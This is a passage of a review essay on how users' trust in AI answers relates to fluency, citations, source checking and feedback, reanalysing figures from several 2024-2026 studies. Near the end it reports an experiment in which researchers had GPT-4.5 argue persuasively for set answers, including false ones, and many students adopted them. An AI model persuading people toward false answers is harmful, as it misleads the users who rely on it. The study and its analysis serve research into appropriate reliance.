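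The largest analysis of how people treat polished AI output is *The AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude. It covers 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January. "Fluency" here means skill in using AI, not smooth writing. Claude classified each conversation by whether the user did any of 11 things, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as an app, a document or a piece of code.

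| What users did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users who were making something gave Claude more direction but questioned it less. With samples of 1,209 and 8,621 conversations, chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The drop in questioning is more striking because these users also refined their artifacts more, and across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as those without it to include questions about Claude's reasoning.

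Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It adds that people may instead be making artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page, or checking the results in ways a transcript wouldn't show, such as running the code. Running a test checks the output more thoroughly than asking "Are you sure?"

The analysis compared conversations that produced artifacts with conversations that didn't. It didn't measure polish, and an artifact can be less polished than an ordinary answer, so the company's statement that "polished outputs coincide with lower rates of critical evaluation" is an interpretation. A better test would compare rough and polished versions of the same document and also record what users did outside the chat.

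Records from other chatbots suggest that cues meant to sound trustworthy don't always make users less critical. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer appealed to research or experts, users were generally more likely to ask for support and to dispute it, even after adjusting for the answer's topic and length. The pattern was similar for answers that expressed uncertainty. This doesn't show that the wording prompted the challenges, because chatbots may appeal to experts more often on disputed subjects. But if such language simply made users more accepting, we would expect them to challenge these answers less often.

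### When fluency is a fair guide

Whether readers are wrong to trust smooth writing depends on which answers they are comparing. Suppose a model that writes clumsily is right 50% of the time and one that writes well is right 90% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about the subject rates every clumsy answer 5 and every polished answer 8. These ratings rank the two models correctly, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either model.

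| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Reader's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy model | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Polished model | 90 | 10 | 8 |

Together the models gave 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which makes 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The reader rates the right answer higher in 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs. The ratings tie in 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 pairs. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

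(4,500 + ½ × 3,400) / 8,400 = 0.74

This is much better than the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for real readers of default explanations, even though this reader judged only the prose. For someone choosing between the two models, the one that writes better is a good choice.

But most people use one assistant at a time. If the polished model's right and wrong answers read alike, the reader rates them all 8, so the AUC is 0.5 and the ratings don't help find the ten wrong answers. An experiment that mixed both models' answers and reported the AUC of 0.74 would greatly overstate how well the same reader could spot errors in either model's answers alone.

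Fluency also stops helping readers tell which model is more accurate once developers can improve style without improving accuracy, as Gudibande and colleagues did. If the clumsy model is trained to write like the polished one, the reader gives all 200 answers an 8. The AUC falls to 0.5, and the reader trusts a model that is right half the time as much as one that is right 90% of the time.

In experiments on reading ease, true statements felt easier to read only when people already knew they were true. These results give little reason to expect a model's true answers to be easier to read than its false ones when the facts are unfamiliar. However, a model's writing could sometimes become awkward when it is wrong, for instance because it contradicts itself.

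Suppose this happens in 20% of the polished model's wrong answers, while 5% of its right answers are awkward for other reasons. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, 20 wrong ones and 45 right ones would read awkwardly. About 31% of the awkward answers would then be wrong, compared with 9% of the smooth ones. If a reader trusted the awkward answers less, their trust ratings would have an AUC of about 0.58. Awkwardness would be a useful warning sign, but the other 80 wrong answers would still read smoothly.

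## What citations do to trust ratings

Citations let users check an answer against outside evidence, which can expose errors that fluent writing hides. But users can also see that an answer has citations without reading the sources, and this alone may affect their trust. Citations help users judge accuracy if they widen the gap between trust in correct answers and trust in incorrect ones. If they raise trust in both equally, they only reassure users. Two of the main experiments on citations can't distinguish these effects because they didn't compare correct answers with incorrect ones.

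### One citation, five citations and random ones

In Ding and colleagues' slider experiment, answers with one citation scored 0.37 points higher than answers with none, and answers with five scored 0.44 points higher. These gaps are 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen answer with citations would be rated higher than a randomly chosen answer without them about 55% of the time.

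The difference of 0.07 between one citation and five could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a single citation may be enough to satisfy people. The difference may also be small because the five-citation answers looked almost the same as the others. Each citation was only a numeral after the answer, and its web address appeared when the participant moved the mouse over it. People can also disagree about how many sources are enough, which an average doesn't show. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and heard both that "one source is enough" and that an answer needs at least ten good ones.

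Ding and colleagues' software found the citations by sending ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and taking the top results. So even the citations they call valid were not the sources of the answer, and they do not report checking whether the pages supported the answer. The search also delayed these answers slightly, which may have affected the comparison.

Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones, taken from other participants' questions. In the abstract, the researchers write that citations increased trust, "a result that held true even when the citations were random". Their tables support a weaker conclusion. In a regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, having a citation adds 0.394 points and having a random one subtracts 0.268. Since the model includes both variables, 0.394 is the gain from valid citations. The gain from random ones is

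0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

The paper does not test whether this differs from zero. Judging by the standard errors in the table, it probably doesn't differ significantly.

Ding and colleagues compared answers without citations, which averaged 7.73, with answers whose random citations people had checked, which averaged 7.55. The difference was not significant (p = .38), but the two could still differ. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the checked answers from about 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The comparison is also uneven, because only a minority checked a citation and they tended to give lower ratings, while the other group includes everyone who saw no citations. A fairer test would use all the ratings of answers with random citations, whether or not anyone checked them. The researchers describe their questions, answers and ratings as publicly available, so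 someone else could run this test and also grade the answers for accuracy.

The penalty for random citations is hard to explain. A random citation looks just like a valid one until someone moves the mouse over it, and participants did so for only about 10% of the cited answers. If people checked both kinds equally often and the whole penalty came from checked answers, the gap among those answers would have to be 0.268 / 0.0977, or about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with valid citations would have to average about 10.3, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. The researchers also found no significant change in ratings after a check, so there is no clear evidence that discovering a bad citation made people distrust later answers. Part of the penalty may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

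The published standard errors understate how much such differences matter. The analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, and some people give high marks to everything. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9 times as large. The gain from valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

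### The same text with and without references

Li and Aral (2025) kept the text of the answers constant in a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They recruited 4,927 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. In March and April 2024, each participant read Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the plain text, and five others saw the same text with an addition or a change in presentation. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged the five.

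| Difference from the plain AI answer | Change in trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Clickable references | +0.091 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 |
| A percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.018 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 |

References raised ratings by an average of 0.091 points, which is a tiny effect. The average would rise by the same amount if one person in 11 raised all five of their ratings by a point and nobody else changed theirs. The rise is about 0.07 standard deviations, so if we randomly picked one answer with references and one without, the one with references would get the higher score about 52% of the time.

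The effect of references is also less certain than the main regression makes it look. Like Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral treat ratings from the same person as independent in that regression, which gives a standard error of 0.020. They also ran a better test, in which they shuffled people between groups at random 500 times. A difference this large appeared in 3% of the shuffles. References therefore probably do raise trust, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.17 points.

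The trust scale passed the usual statistical checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.87 for every question, and all five items were related to a single underlying factor. That factor explained the least variation in responses to the item on bias, only 17% to 32%. These checks concern consistency, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the scale detects errors. Li and Aral noticed mistakes in two of Google's answers. The answer about fighting inflation recommended policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and the answer about vaccines gave far too narrow an age range for a booster. Yet people gave the lowest trust ratings to the answer about gun control, not to either of these.

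References raised trust significantly for only three of the nine questions, including one about inflation that had a faulty answer. One of that answer's references was to an article about deflation, so a careful reader could have noticed a problem from the reference. This result is the experiment's best evidence that references can increase trust in a wrong answer, but it comes from only one answer, and references had no significant effect on trust in the faulty answer about vaccines.

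Answers that 65% to 95% of users had supposedly found helpful scored 0.213 points higher than answers with figures of 5% to 35%, although the software had picked the percentages at random. This difference was more than twice the effect of references.

Uncertainty highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points. The researchers coloured statements green if a valid reference supported them and orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours. If between a third and a half of the highlighted answers were orange-only, two-coloured answers scored, on average, within about 0.05 points of unhighlighted answers. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that highlighting confidence lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", and no group saw answers with only green highlighting. Lower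 trust in answers with orange highlighting may be sensible, since orange marked disputed claims.

### What swapping one link can show

Li and Aral also tested whether people penalise bad references. For seven of the nine questions, they replaced one reference in a second version of the answer. The replacement was a broken link in five cases and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the reference group saw three of the seven altered answers, chosen at random.

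The bad link changed trust by −0.021 points, which was not significant. The same comparison in three groups whose answers had no references, and so nothing to alter, gave differences of −0.012, −0.012 and −0.028, which could only be due to chance.

The experiment shows that people barely react to one bad link among good ones. It does not establish the abstract's claim that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Nobody saw an answer in which every reference was bad, so we don't know whether such an answer would be trusted more than one with no references. Ding and colleagues did replace every citation, and most of the gain in trust seems to have disappeared, although that result is weak for the reasons above.

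The experiment does not rule out a meaningful effect from even a single bad link. When Li and Aral repeated the shuffling test for bad links, the result was consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.07 points to a gain of 0.03. A loss of 0.07 would cancel about three-quarters of the 0.091 points that references added. The estimate for irrelevant links is even less precise because it comes from only two questions, and it does not rule out a loss large enough to cancel the whole gain.

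A broken link also looks like a working one until someone clicks it. If one reader in 20 clicked the bad link and lowered their rating by a full point, the average would fall by only 0.05 points, which this experiment could easily miss. The result is therefore evidence about how links affect typical readers, who mostly don't open them, rather than about how people respond to a link they know is bad.

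### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Sources did help people judge answers in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Three of the researchers also worked on the experiment on medical hedges. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with three links, with a paragraph of explanation, or with both. The links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate.

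| | Answer alone | With sources | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Participant's final answer was right | 44.5% | 52.6% | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Confidence after a correct answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.50 | 5.26 | 5.83 |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |

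Sources made people more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to agree with both. Participants did worse than chance without sources and slightly better than chance with them. The starting level was low because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible than the true ones.

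Sources raised confidence in both correct and wrong answers, but more in correct ones. When the answer came without an explanation, sources raised confidence by 0.95 points if the answer was correct and by 0.51 if it was wrong. With an explanation, the gains were 0.57 and 0.14. In both cases, confidence rose about 0.4 points more for correct answers. Sources can therefore appear to cause over-trust or to help, depending on whether a researcher looks only at wrong answers or only at the gap between correct and wrong ones.

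Participants rated their confidence in their own final answer, so these are not quite trust ratings. Someone who opened a source, found that Theta was wrong and changed their answer had good reason to feel surer. But even with sources, most participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers, so much of the added confidence was probably misplaced. Participants also rated whether each response justified its answer well, which is closer to a judgement of the response itself. When responses had no explanation, adding sources raised this rating by 1.87 points for correct answers and 1.09 for wrong ones.

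These effects were much larger than the 0.091 points that Li and Aral found, partly because a one-sentence answer gives people almost nothing else to judge by, while Google's answers ran to two or three paragraphs. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains in confidence when sources were added to an explanation. Their participants also saw some answers with links and some without, which probably made the links more noticeable. In Li and Aral's experiment, each person saw references on every answer or on none.

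Participants' comments fit both effects. In the exit questionnaire, 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it, which is a good use of sources. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected its answer when there were no sources. In this experiment that was a mistake, because the researchers had added links at random, so a missing link had no bearing on whether the answer was correct.

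Kim and colleagues point out that sources without an explanation are not always the best choice. If Theta were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get 71% of the questions right with sources alone and 77% with sources and explanations, because agreeing with correct answers would matter much more than catching the few wrong ones.

Warren and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in an experiment on factuality indicators, which are labels that help people judge whether an answer is true. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some saw source icons beneath the answer, others saw various statements of the chatbot's confidence, and a control group saw neither. People who saw the source icons trusted the chatbot more than people who saw its confidence as a percentage, but not significantly more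 than the control group.

Across all groups, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect answers at 3.63, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. The wrong gardening answer told people to water a snake plant every day and put it in direct sunlight.

The experiment could only test whether the sight of sources reassures people, because participants were looking at a picture and couldn't open the icons. Its result therefore doesn't show that sources are unhelpful. It is also only weak evidence that seeing sources doesn't reassure people, because the reported statistics imply that the source-icon and control groups had only about 1,040 people combined, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found.

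A third experiment, in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), put the evidence right beside the claim. The claims were a chatbot's statements about a company's data, such as the share of online shoppers who abandon their carts. The citations linked a number to the steps that produced it. For example, the reader might see that the chatbot selected mobile users in South Africa, counted how many added an item to their cart, and subtracted the share who went on to check out.

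Ninety people whose work involved data analysis rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of which were wrong, on a scale from −3 to +3. A third saw no evidence, a third saw the code and its output, and a third saw the citations with the steps already open beside the statement.

| | No evidence | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
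| Reliability of the chatbot overall | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

Without evidence, participants rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. With citations, the correct ones scored almost five points higher. But the interface also marked the errors in red, so participants may have relied on the colour rather than the evidence. The red marks were always right in the experiment, but in practice an AI system would decide what to mark, and if it missed an error, it would present the false claim as verified.

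The group that saw code provides a cleaner test because nothing marked the errors. These participants rated correct statements 2.37 points higher than wrong ones, even though more than half were beginners at coding or had never coded. Evidence can therefore help people judge claims even when the errors aren't marked, at least when the claim is a number and the output shows a different one.

Comparing the last row of the table with an earlier experiment shows that ratings of the chatbot's overall reliability followed accuracy only when people could see the evidence. In the earlier experiment, Law and colleagues showed 90 other people the same ten statements, all of them correct. Participants with citations rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.60 when every statement was correct and 0.77 when four in ten were wrong. Participants without evidence rated it at 1.10 and 1.37, respectively. The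 two experiments had different participants, but Law and colleagues recruited both groups in the same way, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop of almost two points among those with citations.

### When a citation informs

These experiments differ in how much evidence people could see without doing anything. Ding and colleagues' participants saw a numeral, Kim and colleagues' saw web addresses, and Law and colleagues' saw the evidence itself. The benefit was largest where the evidence was visible. Kim and colleagues found something similar within Theta's explanations, three of which contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that were contradicted by their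 explanations, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for short excerpts from a source rather than a bare link, so that they could see which part of the answer came from it. An excerpt saves the reader a click, but the system selects what the reader sees. A sentence about one group of patients might appear to support a claim about all patients, and the reader would have to open the page to notice. With excerpts, readers may therefore be more likely to notice a plain contradiction than evidence taken out of context.

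When a citation doesn't show the evidence, it can inform only people who look it up. One interviewee said they would probably skip that step if they were in a rush. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources increased the average time people spent on a bare answer from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when it was correct and from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes when it was wrong. The larger increase for wrong answers suggests that some people noticed a conflict and spent time resolving it. Most participants never opened a link, so a minority probably did most of the checking behind the improvement.

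A link can be evidence that an answer is correct, even if the user never opens it, when the system provides links more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. For example, if a chatbot is right 80% of the time and adds links to 90% of its correct answers but only 60% of its wrong ones, an answer with links has about an 86% chance of being correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
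| Answers with links | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Answers without links | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A user of this chatbot would be right to trust answers with links more, even without opening the links, and to be suspicious of answers without them. This would no longer be right if the developer added links to every answer, and a user who had learned to rely on links could not easily notice the change.

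Prior knowledge affects whether people recognise what a source shows. In interviews that Kim and colleagues ran before their main experiment, one participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first, then looked at the sources and spotted the mistake. The participant needed little expertise, because anyone can compare two board sizes. If a source on drug interactions contradicted an answer just as clearly, most readers might still be unsure, because they don't know which details matter.

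Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who had not worked in technology. This would be expected if people who know less depend more on visible signs of quality. But how often people used AI made no significant difference, and the researchers did not measure what participants knew about the nine topics. Education is a poor substitute for measuring that knowledge, since an engineering graduate may know nothing about vaccine schedules.

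Someone who already knows the answer gains little from a source, and someone who knows nothing about the subject may not understand the source. Sources may therefore help most when people don't know the answer but would recognise it on the page. Kim and colleagues' questions and Law and colleagues' statements were of this kind, so sources probably worked better in both experiments than they would for harder questions. To test this, researchers could measure what people know about a topic, then give them correct and incorrect answers with links that support the answer, links that contradict it, or no links.

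## What checking sources and learning the truth do to trust

Sources can expose an error only if someone looks at them. Users may also discover an error without checking sources, for example by arriving at a closed museum that a chatbot said was open. Either experience could bring their trust closer to the assistant's real accuracy, but only if they come to trust the assistant less, as well as the answer. In recent experiments, many people didn't check the sources, and some who resisted an assistant's false answers followed its advice soon afterwards.

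### How often people open sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They asked the students to evaluate the accuracy of each answer but did not mention references. Of the nine chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

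The researchers call this a potential "trust gap", but satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and it makes sense to be satisfied with a correct answer. One question was about why leaves change colour in the fall, and some students could judge the answer from what they learned at school. Ouyang and Narechania don't report how many answers were wrong, so we can't tell how often students would have found an error by opening the references they skipped. Twelve students are also too few for a precise estimate, though the low rates fit Ding and colleagues' finding that people hovered over citations for only about 10% of cited answers.

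Click counts also leave out checking that people do elsewhere. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren, Eser and colleagues, most said they verify responses at least some of the time, mainly by looking for other information or inspecting the sources. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) turned to search engines, which chatbots also use to find material. A search may therefore lead the user to the same page that the chatbot's wrong answer came from, and the user may take the match as confirmation.

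People check evidence much more when it is on the same page as the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents without leaving the page, then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources had ordinary web links instead, and they opened at least one for 22% to 28% of answers.

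Convenience probably explains part of this difference, but the tasks also differed. The instructions told participants to imagine they were about to publish the assessments, which gave them a reason to look at the evidence. Explanations from the AI made people less thorough. Among those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw explanations.

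### What people conclude when they look

Checking an answer against its source usually improves people's judgement, but checking it against another AI's explanation may not. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced some of the facts with plausible false ones, so about 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could check the entries against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each entry, and a third saw an explanation from a language model that the researchers had asked to justify the entry.

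| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting material (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The three groups were about equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. Let h be the share of correct answers that people accepted and f the share of wrong answers they accepted. Then

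acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3f

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(2f − 1). For the group with AI explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so f is about 0.60, meaning these participants accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with the three paragraphs.

The facts were equally accurate in all three groups, so the extra point of trust in the last group must come from the explanations. A company that compared these ratings would conclude that the AI was best in the group where users missed the most errors. Participants also trusted an AI's account of the article exactly as much as other participants trusted the article itself.

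People given the article or the paragraphs were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read the default explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. For both the article group and the paragraph group, the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected average 0.82, which can be read like an AUC. The average for people with AI explanations is 0.69. But some of the errors were easy to spot with the text in view, such as a study in Scotland that the table placed in Canada. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who mostly ignored the supporting material, so their results apply to people who check it.

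Explanations did less harm in the fact-checking experiment. Participants relied on 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation and 32.1% or 39.5% when they had one, depending on its type, but none of these differences was significant. They could open the evidence and compare it with the explanation, while the people who saw explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had no access to the article.

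Spending more time on sources doesn't always change trust. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 Americans used a chatbot that cited web pages to help them write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four source displays. People whose source list was hidden behind a button averaged 69 seconds reading sources, compared with 23 seconds for people who saw a preview when they hovered over a citation. The type of display had no significant effect on ratings of trust, transparency or confidence.

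This result does not necessarily count against the ratings. He and Liu didn't plant any false answers, and people who find that a source supports an answer have no reason to lower their trust. The experiment also had only about 93 people per design, so it could have missed a small effect. The result does suggest that a company can't judge from trust ratings whether a new display has made people read more. The participants had to cite at least four sources, yet in every group they opened an average of fewer than one per exchange with the chatbot.

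### Stated trust and following advice

In the fact-checking experiment, people who said they trusted the AI more tended to follow it more often, with a correlation of .425. If both measures were roughly bell-shaped, the more trusting person would follow the AI more often in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs.

The square of .425 is .18, so trust accounts for about 18% of the differences between people in how often they followed the AI. Some of the remaining 82% is probably chance, because eight choices are a rough measure of anyone's habits. The rest could come from what people already knew, how cautious they were or what they found in the evidence. The link between attitude and behaviour may be even weaker than it looks, because the trust questionnaire also asked about intentions, and people who had just followed the AI several times might well say they would rely on it.

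A single trust score also can't explain why someone follows one verdict and not the next. The same participants followed 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, although each person's trust score was the same for all eight claims.

The figure of .425 is also hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues report the correlation separately for the three groups that saw different explanations, and all three values are negative: −.35, −.17 and −.35. Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall if the groups differ greatly in both trust and reliance, but the paper reports no significant differences in either. A sign error would not fully explain the discrepancy, because the three values would average only about .29 with their signs reversed. At least one set of figures is probably wrong, and someone with the data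 could find out which.

Other experiments support a positive relationship. Irons and colleagues found a correlation of .57 between trust in the AI and the share of its answers that people accepted. Part of this correlation arises because AI explanations raised both trust and acceptance. Among people who saw the same kind of supporting material, the published averages imply a correlation of about .49. Kopka and colleagues also found positive correlations, of .35 and .24, for health advice.

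These correlations may differ partly because the researchers recorded different numbers of decisions per person. Kopka and colleagues recorded one; Warren, Shklovski and colleagues recorded eight; and Irons and colleagues recorded fifteen. The correlations rise in the same order, as they would if recording more decisions gave a more reliable measure of each person's behaviour. The studies also used different tasks and trust scales, which could also explain the differences.

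People who were given AI explanations trusted the answers more and accepted more of them, including more of the wrong ones. So even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show that trust ratings measure accuracy.

### Whether distrust causes checking or checking causes distrust

People who trusted the fact-checking AI less said they had relied on the evidence more, with a correlation of −.29. Distrust may have made them check. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking may also have caused distrust. Another wrote that when the AI's decision contradicted the evidence, "this makes me feel that the AI was less trustworthy". A third possibility is that cautious people both check more and give lower ratings. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

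Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so someone who checked all eight carefully could have found four errors. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same person would probably find none, and checking would mostly reassure them. If distrustful people still used the evidence more with such a system, it would be hard to argue that checking had caused their distrust.

Experiments with random assignment provide better evidence, but their results differ. In the fact-checking experiment, people without explanations opened far more of the evidence, but their trust did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. So opening more documents probably had no large effect on trust, unless the explanations reduced trust by a similar amount. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the article or extracts from it trusted the AI less than people who read an explanation.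 It isn't clear whether the article lowered trust or the explanation raised it, because everyone had something to check the answers against.

Irons and colleagues suggest that trusting an AI and accepting its answers may each increase the other. People who accept more answers may conclude that the AI is accurate, which raises their trust and makes them less critical of the next answer. Researchers could test this by changing people's trust before they see any answers. For example, they could tell one group that an assistant is usually right and another that it often makes mistakes, show both groups the same answers, and count how many sources each group opens.

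Real conversations can partly test whether finding one error makes people suspicious of later answers. In the records that Biswas and Lin analysed, users who had just disputed an answer were 24.6 percentage points more likely to dispute the next one than users who had just accepted an answer. Most of this gap arises because some conversations contain many disputes throughout. When the researchers shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, the gap was still 18.3 points, so only about 6 points depend on the user's previous reply. For requests for evidence, the equivalent figure is about 3 points.

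Some of those 6 points may come from users repeating an objection because the chatbot hasn't fixed the error. Most of the repetition seems to depend on the conversation as a whole. For example, 14.0% of technical help conversations were among the most critical tenth, compared with 5.2% of writing conversations. A user debugging code quickly finds out whether an answer works, feedback that someone asking about history rarely gets.

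### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

In November 2026, Cameron Jones and colleagues published four experiments that varied both an assistant's accuracy and whether people found out about it, under the title *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

The 123 undergraduates in Experiment 1 answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" by text message. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and had allowed it to say false things.

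The assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, which was about a question the student had been unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer, and it was right for about half of the students. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then learned the correct answer. Experiment 2 was the same, except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers.

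At the end, students rated the assistant's reliability by saying how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation. They also rated how often it had been wrong.

| | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With feedback (Experiment 1)** | | | |
| Adopted the assistant's last answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Reliability (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often it was wrong (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
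| **Without feedback (Experiment 2)** | | | |
| Adopted the assistant's last answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Reliability (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The differences in reliability ratings were not significant, but with only 35 to 50 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. Accuracy may have affected the ratings slightly, but they showed no sign of a difference between an assistant that was always wrong and one that was right half the time.

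With feedback, the always-wrong assistant's reliability rating was much lower. But the always-right assistant's rating was only 0.2 points higher than that of the assistant that was right half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so being right half the time was no better than guessing.

The students knew that the always-wrong assistant had made four errors, but 61% still adopted its last answer. They had been unsure of their own answers, but 61% is significantly higher than the 40% or so that Jones and colleagues estimate would have switched by chance. When a question has only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can pick the opposite answer, but most of the students didn't do this.

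People may expect to react more strongly than they do. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren, Eser and colleagues said that if a chatbot claimed to be confident but gave a wrong answer, "I would probably not use AI again."

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so something other than feedback might explain the difference in their results. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a last question that students had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

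| Adopted the false answer after a conversation | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant. Feedback again helped students learn which assistant to follow, but an assistant with a perfect record persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been almost sure of. People who base their trust on an assistant's record will be easier to mislead when it makes a rare mistake.

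Students in other groups saw only an answer, with no argument for it. With feedback, 25% followed a false hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people could learn from an assistant's record without a conversation, but only if they knew the correct answers.

### Whether a good record raises trust

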